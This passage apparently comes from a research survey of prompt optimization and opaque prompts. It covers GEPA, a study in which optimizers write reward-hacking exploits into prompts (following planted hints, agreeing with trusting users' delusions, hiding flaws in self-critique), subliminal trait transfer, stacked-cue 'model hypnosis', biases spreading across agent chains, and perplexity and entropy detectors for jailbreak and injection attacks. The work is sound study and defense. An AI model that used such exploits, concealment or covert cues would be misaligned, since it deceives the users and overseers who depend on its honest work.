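The prime-number prompt specifies a result that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is nearly a definition of a prime number. A reader could work out the intention from this hint, but would be wrong to expect the model to act on it.

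## When an optimizer writes plain instructions

OPRO's optimizing model received little information besides scores, so it could only guess why one wording did better than another. Newer optimizers also read the failed attempts. A model that can see where an answer went wrong tends to write a readable rule against that mistake. The strongest case that optimized text can stay readable comes from one of these optimizers, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), and from an experiment in which it learned to cheat.

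### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the work between two language models. The executor does the task using the current system prompt, and the optimizer reads the results and rewrites that prompt. GEPA starts with a pool that holds one simple prompt and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

1. Draw a prompt from the pool.
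2. Run the executor with it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. Show the optimizer the prompt, the executor's attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Have the optimizer work out what helped and what hurt, and write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revision on the same batch, and discard it if the average score is no higher.
6. Otherwise, score it on a separate set of validation tasks and add it to the pool.

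At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation tasks.

The draw in step 1 keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. GEPA considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, prompt B solves only task 3, and prompt C solves only task 1. C ties with A on task 1, but GEPA drops it because A also solves task 2. A has the best score on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA draws A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. On four tests with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

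Across six tests, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights raised it to 48.9%, although it used 24,000 attempts per test and GEPA used only 1,839 to 7,051. Reinforcement learning did better on one test, a set of competition mathematics problems.

The prompts also transferred well to another model. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 62.0% with prompts written for Qwen3-8B, compared with 53.0% with the starting prompts and 65.2% with prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts therefore probably did not depend mainly on quirks of one model.

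Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt that GEPA wrote for a system that searches for documents, summarizes the results and then searches again. The prompt began as a single line naming the inputs and the output of the second search. The final version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves, and it warns against just rephrasing the question. In its example, the first summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. A person who had watched the system fail for a while could have written these instructions, and a reader can see why they would help.

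Neither GEPA's scoring nor that of gradient search rewards clarity, but GEPA tries only prompts that a language model writes when asked for better instructions. It also tries far fewer candidates than most token-level optimizers, so an odd wording probably has less chance of scoring best by chance. The prompts about burnt scrolls came from a similar loop whose optimizer was instructed to avoid the task's subject, so whether an optimizer produces readable rules about the task depends on what it is asked to write.

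### Rewards with a loophole

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the GEPA optimizer on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring to test whether a reader could detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. More exactly, reward hacking is behavior that raises the proxy reward, the score the optimizer receives, while lowering the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

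They built three environments. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by following the hint. One kind of hint was a fake piece of Python code that accepted only a particular letter.

In another experiment, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and notes on past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The model earned the reward by agreeing with trusting users and by responding sensibly to skeptical ones, for example by showing empathy and offering a more realistic explanation.

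In the last environment, a word game, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its links might be invalid. A grading model read the whole answer, including the self-criticism, so leaving out problems with weak links raised the score.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the optimizers in separate runs. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model on the same flawed rewards with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in its weights, so a reviewer has to look for signs of the exploit in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

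A model can carry out any of these exploits without written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll chose them for that reason, so the comparison favors prompts by design. They don't expect the same advantage for complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, which a model usually has to plan in writing.

### Prompts compared with written reasoning

Their main measure covers only the cases in which the model used the exploit:

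recall = exploited cases where the text describes the exploit / all exploited cases.

GPT-5 judged whether the optimized prompt (for GEPA) or the chain of thought (for the trained models) described the exploit.

Prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually described it, and more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The gap was smallest on the hinted questions, partly because Qwen tends to mention the hints even before training. Two people also labeled small samples by hand, using the same instructions as the judge, and the table gives both people's counts.

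| Environment | Prompts that describe the exploit (of 15) | Reasoning texts that describe it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 15 and 15 | 12 and 11 |
| Trusting users | 11 and 11 | 1 and 4 |
| Word chains | 8 and 7 | 0 and 0 |

Half of each sample came from prompts or models with exploit rates below 60%, so some of the prompts without a description may have led to the exploit only by chance.

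The judge agreed with the people on 88% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 93%. Reasoning was harder to judge than prompts. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the two models disagreed on 4.2% of prompts and 18.0% of reasoning texts. With the new judge, the estimated recall for trained models that nearly always agreed with trusting users would rise from 0.45 to about 0.75, which would narrow the prompts' lead but not eliminate it.

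A description of an exploit doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Depending on the environment, 78% to 87% of the prompts the judge flagged led to the exploit at least 40% of the time. In many of the failures, the hint was an earlier answer. The system prompt told Qwen to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to anchor on it, and Qwen often followed the user's message. Deleting the user's instruction raised the average reward for one such prompt from 0.69 to 0.87.

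### Most runs asked for exploits

The optimizer models seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking, probably because of their safety training. In three of the four versions of the experiment, Biddulph and Carroll therefore told the models to look for exploits and write them into the prompt. These instructions make it less surprising that the optimizers described the exploits clearly.

This request barely changed recall on the hinted questions. In each of the other two environments, only one run without the request produced prompts with an exploitation rate above 60%. In the word game, that run's prompts had a recall of 0.32, compared with 0.93 for similar prompts from runs with the request and 0.01 for the trained models' reasoning.

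Biddulph and Carroll conclude that the request isn't the main reason prompts beat reasoning, and the numbers support that conclusion. But a company reviewing an ordinary optimized prompt faces the same situation as in the run with 0.32, where most of the exploitation came without a clear description. A single run can't show how typical that is.

In some runs, the optimizer also received answers from a model already trained on the task. This raised the final reward in the word game by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method offers a way to turn some of what a model has learned into readable text. Still, in two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the trained models. Some of what those models learned may be hard to put into a prompt, or the optimizers may have missed it.

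### Removing the exploit and shortening the rest

A reviewer who finds an exploit in a prompt can delete it, which isn't possible with weights. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the exploit and had the model remove every passage likely to cause the exploit. In all three environments, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. In the word game, the share of answers that used the exploit fell from 47% to 25%, and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

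Sanitization sometimes removed most of a prompt. One prompt for questions with fake grading code instructed the model to choose whatever answer the code accepted, regardless of the facts. After sanitization, only a sentence about how to format the answer remained.

When Gemini had only a general definition of exploiting flaws in the scoring, it did about as well as before in the first two environments, but in the word game the exploitation rate fell only to 43%. Gemini had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless unless the reader knows that every user in this environment asks for a critique.

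Long prompts also contain rules that do nothing, which makes the important ones harder to find. To remove them, Gemini divided each prompt into small segments and proposed five combinations to delete. The program scored the shortened prompts and gave Gemini the scores before the next round. After 20 rounds, the program kept the prompts that offered the best reward for their length.

In every environment, this cut prompts to less than half their original length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and descriptions of the exploit did not become less common. One prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The shortened prompt still included the instruction to follow the grading code. The test covered only prompts that described the exploit before shortening.

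### Longer prompts and stricter rules

Even a readable prompt written by an optimizer can take a lot of reviewing. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) defines "prompt hygiene" as how practical a prompt is to read and maintain. The paper measures a prompt's length, its repetition of three-word sequences and its similarity to the original. A judge also gives the prompt up to two points each for readability, for asking for the right level of detail, and for how easily someone could find and fix a faulty instruction.

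Researchers compared two optimizers on 148 writing tasks with requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. TextGrad has a language model criticize an output, then uses the criticism to guide the next change, as gradient search uses slopes. In PrefPO, a model compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, and the optimizer rewrites the prompt that produced the worse output. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, tells the optimizer to change as little as possible.

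| Prompts | Length relative to original | Quality rating by GPT-4.1 (0–6) | Flagged for prompt hacking | Tasks where all 20 outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 2.76 | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 5.16 | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 5.26 | 31% | 75.7% |

One task asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed question. TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long. It banned apostrophes, accented letters and titles, and told the model to check the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's prompt was 350 characters long, and both prompts passed every time. Each of TextGrad's rules makes sense on its own, but learning which ones matter would take a lot of testing.

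"Prompt hacking", in the fourth column, means adding restrictions the task doesn't require so that outputs are more likely to pass the check. For example, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. The new requirement is visible in the prompt, but only someone who knows the original request would recognize it as a problem, much like the ban on critique in the word game.

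The percentages for prompt hacking are rough. GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts, and no person checked its work. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including a request for business ideas that asked for an answer in English, which wasn't one of the requirements being checked. The difference between the optimizers is large enough that some errors of this kind wouldn't erase it.

People who rated the prompts for a sample of ten tasks also preferred PrefPO's, scoring them 3.53 to 2.60, but agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Singhal and colleagues left GEPA out of this comparison because it searches for one system prompt to use on many inputs, and here every task needed its own prompt.

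### Instructions that worked indirectly

Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unintelligible prompt. They did find a few prompts that led to reward hacking without describing it, most often after sanitization had removed the main description but left other parts.

One instruction left after sanitization was to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID". With that instruction in its prompt, the model supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the answer from the fake grading code more often. Sanitization reduced the exploitation in such cases but didn't stop it.

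The third case came from GEPA directly, in an earlier version of the word game. The prompt had two rules: never use a weak connection, and always make the chain three words long. When the model couldn't follow both, it typically used a weak connection without saying it was weak, possibly to look as if it had followed both.

Biddulph and Carroll don't consider these cases a major obstacle, because they think a careful person could probably notice that the instruction looked unusual or unnecessary and remove it. That is plausible for the jargon, since a chatbot talking to a worried user has no obvious need for "RFID". The two rules for the word game are harder to catch because both sound like ordinary quality standards, and a reader would have to foresee that the model would resolve the conflict by concealing a flaw. The experiment didn't test whether readers could foresee this, because the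 people who labeled the prompts had a description of the exploit.

A model may also use an exploit without being instructed to, in which case reviewing the prompt alone would miss it. In that earlier version of the game, Qwen rarely criticized its own chains whatever the system prompt, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction forbidding criticism. Biddulph and Carroll had to make the user's request for criticism more forceful before they could study the exploit.

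They tested only one executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They expect other models to follow such instructions similarly, because the tasks are simple once the prompt explains the exploit. But Qwen had trouble with conflicting instructions, which suggests that this could vary from model to model.

### Trivia that ruined the answers

GEPA can also produce a readable prompt with a hidden effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so the search favored prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompts could add information such as trivia, but they couldn't contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it.

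The starting prompt told the model to answer the question and put its final answer at the end in a set format. The version GEPA found kept those instructions and added remarks that honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river and dolphins sleep with one eye open. On 30 new problems, with five attempts at each, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer from the instructions instead of filling in a number. It may still have solved many of the problems, so the drop doesn't show that the irrelevant facts made it worse at math. The format instruction can't be the whole cause, because the starting prompt contained it too. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the strict format and the irrelevant facts.

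A reviewer might have deleted the remark about honey as pointless, but would have been unlikely to guess that it could help make the model leave out its answers. The optimizer didn't need to predict this either, because it only had to write a few variations in plain English, and scoring them identified one that worked.

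## Ordinary text whose wording steers the answer

Irrelevant text can also steer a model toward a particular answer, rather than only making its answers worse, as the remarks about honey and the Nile did. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favorite animal. The probability that it would answer "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

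Subliminal prompting biases a model by putting an unrelated word or number in its context, without changing its weights. Zur and colleagues tried it with 18 animals, each paired with its own number, and it worked for 12. A reader can see that such a prompt expresses a strong preference, but can't tell from the number 23 that the animal is a cat.

### How a number could favor an animal

Zur and colleagues found the numbers by instructing the model to love owls, asking for its favorite animal and looking at the probabilities of all possible next tokens. "Owl" was the most probable. All the numbers were improbable, but "087" was more probable than most. When they told the model to love 087 instead, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most probable tokens.

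Their explanation is token entanglement. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score,

score of a token = u · h,

where h is the model's internal state at the point where the answer begins, u is a learned list of numbers for that token (its output vector), and the dot is the dot product. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h has only a few thousand coordinates, so the output vectors can't all be independent of one another. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" point partly the same way, a change in h that raises one score tends to raise the other. An instruction to love 087 would then give "owl" an advantage over other animals.

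If so, numbers whose output vectors are more similar to an animal's should favor that animal more. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested this with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The average correlation between similarity and effect was 0.188 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 on the 70-billion-parameter version. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in effect on the smaller model and 1% on the larger one. Entanglement may contribute, but most of the differences between the numbers' effects must come from something else.

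Velmurugan then tested at which layer the internal state starts to determine the answer. Velmurugan ran two prompts that differed only in the number and, partway through the layers, copied the state at the answer position from the first run into the second. If the animal scores then followed the first prompt's number, the copied state already controlled the answer. On a scale where 1 means full control, the result halfway through the layers was 0.04 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 70B model, rising above 0.97 for both near the last layer.

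In the larger model, the number has therefore had most of its effect by the middle of the network, long before the network uses the output vectors. The middle is layer 16 of 32 in one model and layer 40 of 80 in the other. Copying the whole state can't show which part of it matters.

The single-token entanglement explanation also has a problem with models that split numbers into several tokens. Velmurugan scored whole three-digit numbers on two small Qwen3 models and found no positive link between how much an animal made a number more likely and how much that number made the animal more likely. Both models were much smaller than the one Zur and colleagues used, so the cat result may still be sound. In a student poster, *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues report that the effect sometimes stayed strong when they wrote the number in Roman, Chinese or Thai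 numerals, which an explanation based on one token's output vector doesn't predict.

### The same kind of bias in the weights

Subliminal prompting takes its name from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that doesn't visibly express it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. A "teacher" model whose system prompt tells it to love pandas, for example, continues lists of random numbers. A program keeps only the properly formatted lists. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, then trains on 10,000 of them. When researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, it names pandas more often.

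Number lists from a teacher model that favored Donald Trump raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that named him from 0.06% to 78%. But number lists had less effect on Gemma-3-4B and almost none on Ministral-8B. Lists from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals.

The panda lists are almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary ones. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do it, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell them apart better than chance.

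Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement as the explanation here too, suggesting that a teacher told to love owls writes numbers like 087 slightly more often. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the effect doesn't need entanglement and depends on rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributes to the effect in number lists but isn't the main cause.

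Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single vector added to the model's internal state, and that training gives the student a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

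Hu and colleagues point out that training a student on a prompted teacher's outputs is a case of context distillation, a method for building a prompt's effect into a model's weights. They use this connection to recover hidden prompts from data. Prompting and training are still not interchangeable, since a prompt works only while it is in the context. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning also outperformed prompting on two tasks, including counting letters.

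A trained bias can also depend on the context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen a system prompt that named it ChatGPT and trained it on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Qwen then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same system prompt, but in only 1% under its default one. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a training method that changes only a small add-on to the weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right settings*, reports that training all the weights does produce the effect with more data and a suitable learning rate.

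### Building a prompt from weak cues

In subliminal learning, thousands of training examples each push a model slightly in the same direction. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler apply this idea to a single prompt by combining many cues. Each cue is a small choice of content or wording that neither tells the model what to answer nor gives it evidence.

Their method starts with a template, a text with slots and a set of options for each slot. The full story about the walk has 20 sentences with ten versions of each, which allows 10^20 different stories, far too many to test. The method finds the most effective ones in four steps:

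1. Fill every slot at random, 12,000 times, and record the log-odds of the model's answer to the question that follows.
2. Use these results to estimate the effect of every option.
3. Pick the 100 prompts with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest.
4. Run the model on these 200 prompts and keep the most extreme one in each direction.

The prediction is a simple sum,

predicted log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L),

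where L is the number of slots, s₁ is the option in the first slot, β₁(s₁) is its estimated effect, and β₀ is a constant. For the story, the method has to estimate only 200 effects and the constant. Each version of a sentence appears in about 1,200 of the random prompts, so even a tiny effect shows up in the averages. Finding the best combination is also easy, because the best option for one slot doesn't depend on the others.

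Boix-Adsera and Tessler tried this on 16 open models that answered without written reasoning. They asked each model whether it prefers 5 or 7, whether it is conscious, and whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Across all combinations of model, cue and question, the sum accounted for a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds on random prompts that had not been used for the estimates. In most cases the figure was between 54% and 93%, and it was lowest for typos.

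A formula that fits random prompts could still fail on extreme ones. To check this, they drew options with probabilities proportional to e^(τβ). Setting τ to zero gives random prompts, and raising τ makes options that push toward one answer more likely. The measured log-odds often followed the formula's predictions far beyond the range of the random prompts.

### Why small effects add up to a large one

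The gap in log-odds between the most extreme prompts averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. A search can produce a gap this large by combining many weak cues, without finding any unusually powerful words. Suppose a prompt has 20 cues and each shifts the log-odds by 1, up or down. In random prompts, most of these shifts cancel out, and the standard deviation is √20, about 4.5. If all 20 point up in one prompt and down in another, the prompts are 40 apart, nearly nine times the standard deviation. The chance that random wording would make all 20 point up is about one in a million, so such a prompt is much more likely to come from a search than from luck.

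Paraphrasing the short, six-sentence version of the story raised Qwen3-8B's log-odds of "yes" by 10.0. If every sentence contributed equally, each would add 1.67:

| Sentences replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 6% | 25% | 64% | 91% | 98% | 99.93% |

A single step from 6% to 25% is large enough for a tester to notice. In a longer text, each sentence can make a smaller shift. Over 20 sentences, the same total needs only 0.5 per sentence, and one step raises "yes" from 6% to just under 10%.

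A third version of the story pushed the other way, lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%. This shift of 12.5 is larger than the one toward "yes", but someone who read only the answers would miss it, because the answer is "no" both before and after.

To measure how evenly the slots share the work, Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculate an effective number of slots,

L_eff = (g₁ + … + g_L)² / (g₁² + … + g_L²),

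where g₁ is the difference between the effects of the first slot's options in the two extreme prompts. If all slots contribute equally, L_eff is the full number of slots. If one slot does everything, it is 1. The table gives one of their printed examples for each kind of cue.

| Cue | Model and answer | Probability, lowest → highest | Effective slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a list | Qwen2.5-32B, "yes" to causing one harm | 0% → 100% | 9.3 of 10 |
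| Paraphrases of the story | Gemma-2-9B, "yes" to being conscious | 0% → 100% | 17.6 of 20 |
| Typos in the story | Qwen3-8B, "yes" to causing one harm | 0% → 97% | 16.9 of 20 |
| Values in a block of request metadata | Qwen3-14B, 5 over 7 | 0% → 100% | 4.0 of 12 |

These are the clearer cases. Animal lists changed which answer was more likely for most models and questions, but other cues did so less consistently. When a model already strongly favored one answer, its log-odds could shift a lot without making the other answer more likely.

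### How hidden are the cues?

Some of these prompts are easier to explain than others. In the metadata example, much of the effect came from the request's priority field, which a reader could easily guess because that field was 5 in the prompt that made the model choose 5.

The animal lists also follow a pattern that people can recognize. The list that made Qwen2.5-32B accept causing a harm included a wasp, a rat, a viper, a vulture and a hornet. The list for the opposite answer included a penguin, a guinea pig and a red panda. Someone who saw both lists and the question could probably match each list to its answer, but a reviewer who saw only one list would have no reason to connect it with an ethical question.

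Paraphrases and typos are harder to interpret. In the example where typos changed Gemma-2-9B's answer about consciousness, the typos in the "no" version were mostly missing full stops, while those in the "yes" version were mostly misspelled words. A reader can see this difference but would have no reason to expect those answers from it. Paraphrases and typos are the clearest examples of readable text with a hidden effect, since they don't hint at the answer as the stories about first breaths did.

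Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a weak but real association with one of the answers, and that models may learn this association from ordinary text. The animal lists fit this idea well, but for typos it remains speculation.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could in principle identify a list of animals as irrelevant. Its answer probabilities are also harder to measure, because the reasoning differs each time. Boix-Adsera and Tessler therefore recorded one answer for each of 2,500 to 20,000 random prompts and estimated the cue effects from those answers. They tested the selected prompts with 100 new answers each, so that a lucky result during the search couldn't inflate the final figure.

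| Model and reasoning effort | Cue | Answer | Share, lowest → highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (low, medium and high) | Animals in a list | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | Animals in a list | 5 over 7 | 1% → 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (low) | Typos in the story | "Yes" to causing one harm | 31% → 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | Themes of an essay collection | "Disagree" with causing one harm | 8% → 76% |

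Written reasoning doesn't protect a model from these cues. For Claude Sonnet 5, the "yes" list contained a chimpanzee, a dolphin, a whale and a bear, which people often consider conscious, but also a trout and an eel. The themes for GPT-5.6 Sol are also somewhat related to the question. The list that produced disagreement included "injury", "mercy" and "violence".

The table doesn't show how often such models can be steered, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler searched only combinations where random prompts had already produced a mix of both answers. Answers from a commercial model cost money, and the method needs many more samples to detect an effect when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

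### Other models and other wordings

Most pairs of models, especially within a family such as Qwen, shared the direction of effect, meaning that the prompt for "yes" gave the second model higher log-odds of "yes" than the prompt for "no" did. This is a weak requirement, because it would be met half the time by chance and the second model's answer didn't have to change. Animal lists and some of the paraphrases and metadata transferred significantly better than chance, but typos did not. This would be expected if models share associations with animals but differ in how they process misspelled words.

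One defense is to reword a prompt before the model reads it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler had Claude Fable 5 write 15 paraphrases of the sentence "Your favorite things are …", then ran the same 1,000 animal lists with the original and each paraphrase on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The new wording shifted the answers overall but barely changed the animals' effects relative to one another.

They take this as a sign that paraphrasing may not remove the cues, but the test reworded only the text around the list and left every animal in place. If the cues are paraphrases, rewording the whole story would replace them with other versions whose effects should mostly cancel out. A spelling checker would remove most of the typos. Lists of content, such as the animals, are harder to defend against because replacing the items would change the text's meaning. No one has published a test of these defenses against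 model hypnosis yet.

Another appendix asks how much the simple sum misses. Cues might interact, so that "cat" has one effect next to "rat" and another next to "pig". To measure this exactly, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave each of ten slots only two options and ran all 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. With two slots, coded as x₁ and x₂ with values of +1 or −1, the log-odds are exactly

log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂,

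and the variance across the four prompts is b₁² + b₂² + b₁₂². The last term measures the interaction. Ten slots work the same way, with additional terms for groups of three or more.

On Qwen2.5-7B, single animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance and interactions between pairs for another 9.5%. Results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, for longer lists and for paraphrased sentences. Because the interactions are small, an attacker loses little by ignoring them. This makes the defender's task harder, since there may be no unusual combination of words to look for.

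### What the experiments leave open

Each of the three questions allowed only two answers, and none had a factual answer that the model could be sure of. A model choosing between 5 and 7 has no good reason to prefer either, so a slight cue can decide its answer. If it could answer freely, it might say that it has no preference. The results therefore don't show that the same cues would change a free-form answer or an answer to a factual question.

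Large shifts could still matter when a model is fairly confident. If cues worked as strongly on such a question, moving the log-odds by 10 would lower the probability of an answer from 99% to about 0.5%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also cite two other methods, SECA and REALISTA, for finding rephrasings that make models state falsehoods, so wording can probably steer answers to factual questions too.

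The experiments measured one answer immediately after the cues, so they don't show the lasting change that the word "hypnosis" suggests. They didn't test whether cues can give a model a goal that it pursues through a long task, or whether the effect lasts over several turns of conversation. The method also requires knowing the question in advance and running the model thousands of times.

The mechanism is unknown as well. One possibility follows from the way a model scores tokens. If each answer is a single token, their log-odds are exactly

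log-odds of "yes" = (u_yes − u_no) · h.

If each cue added its own fixed vector to the state h, the effects on the log-odds would add up as the formula assumes. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt acts much like an added vector, which is consistent with this explanation. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler didn't look inside the models, and it isn't obvious why so many layers of nonlinear computation would produce such a simple result.

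### Passing a bias from agent to agent

Boix-Adsera and Tessler warn that AI agents could use stacked cues to send each other hidden signals. No experiment has tested that, but *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias from subliminal prompting spreads through a group of agents.

Weckbecker and colleagues connected six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain, each writing a message to the next. The first agent's system prompt told it to love a three-digit number, such as 613, and a user asked it to spread that preference. The other agents had ordinary system prompts. The researchers had tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers and kept the ten that most steered answers toward each target animal, which for 613 was a lion. After the conversation, they showed each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favorite animal. They discarded conversations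 that mentioned the target animal, which made up less than 1% of the total.

Averaged over the ten numbers, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the unprompted model did, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. With the most effective number, the first agent named them 1,386 times as often and the sixth 9.4 times as often. These factors look large because the unprompted model rarely named lions. Its rate was at most 0.07%, since 1,386 times that rate cannot exceed 100%. The sixth agent therefore named lions in less than 1% of its answers even with the most effective number.

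Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate for lions, so the chosen numbers caused only part of the increase. Compared with these conversations, which Weckbecker and colleagues used as a control, the ten chosen numbers raised the rate 20-fold on average in the first agent, 5-fold in the third and 2-fold in the sixth. Across ten animals, nearly all the differences were significant for the first three agents, but only six were significant for the fourth agent and three for the sixth. The bias persisted, but for most animals it was too weak to detect by the end of the chain.

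Another experiment, with three agents, used numbers that made the model answer more or less truthfully on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without any conversation, the model got 78.7% right. After a conversation, the third agent averaged 74.2% with the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% with the "deceitful" ones. The 0.4-point difference is statistically significant, but the conversation lowered accuracy about ten times as much. *Thought Virus* originally had "viral misalignment" in its title, but the version listed at the ICML 2026 conference refers more cautiously to spreading subliminal biases.

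The first agent in these conversations openly praised the number, later agents usually repeated it, and each one could pick up the bias from seeing it again. Someone reading the messages would notice a strange enthusiasm for 613 and could delete the mentions of it without knowing that the number had anything to do with lions. Weckbecker and colleagues expect each model to connect its own numbers with a given animal, so the bias should also fade if the next agent runs on a different model.

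## Finding out what a prompt does when reading it fails

A reviewer who can't tell from reading a text what it will do can use a program to measure how unusual the text is, or to search for plain words that have the same effect. The reviewer can also change parts of the text and compare the outputs, or run the model with and without the text. Each method works on some kinds of opaque prompt and fails on others, and the reviewer usually doesn't know in advance which kind is present.

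### Perplexity filters

The check that takes the least compute is a perplexity filter, which flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. It works well on the nonsense that gradient search produces. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a filter caught every GCG prompt when its threshold was the highest perplexity in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. Adding a fluency penalty to the search didn't help the attacker much, because the attacks soon became less effective than the plain requests. The filter can also flag harmless prompts.

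Attacks written in natural language get past these filters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested emails containing hidden text designed to make Google's Gemini send the user's passport number to an attacker. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the random-token attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the natural-language attacks.

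Pratap and colleagues found the same with 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, such as requests to play a character with no safety rules. Across five thresholds and six open models, the perplexity check flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The result shows that a text can be dangerous without being statistically unusual, but it is only weak evidence about opaque prompts, because a person could guess what most of these prompts are for.

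### Detecting a change partway through

Some newer search methods produce fluent suffixes. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. On LLaMA-2-7B, a random attack had higher perplexity than a random harmless prompt only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

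Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it reads that token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) ln p(v | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A search for fluent suffixes has more plausible tokens to choose from where entropy is high. It can therefore keep perplexity low and still leave a long stretch of raised entropy.

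To find such a stretch, the detector compares each token's entropy with the median entropy of the system prompt and divides by the typical spread, giving Zₜ. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

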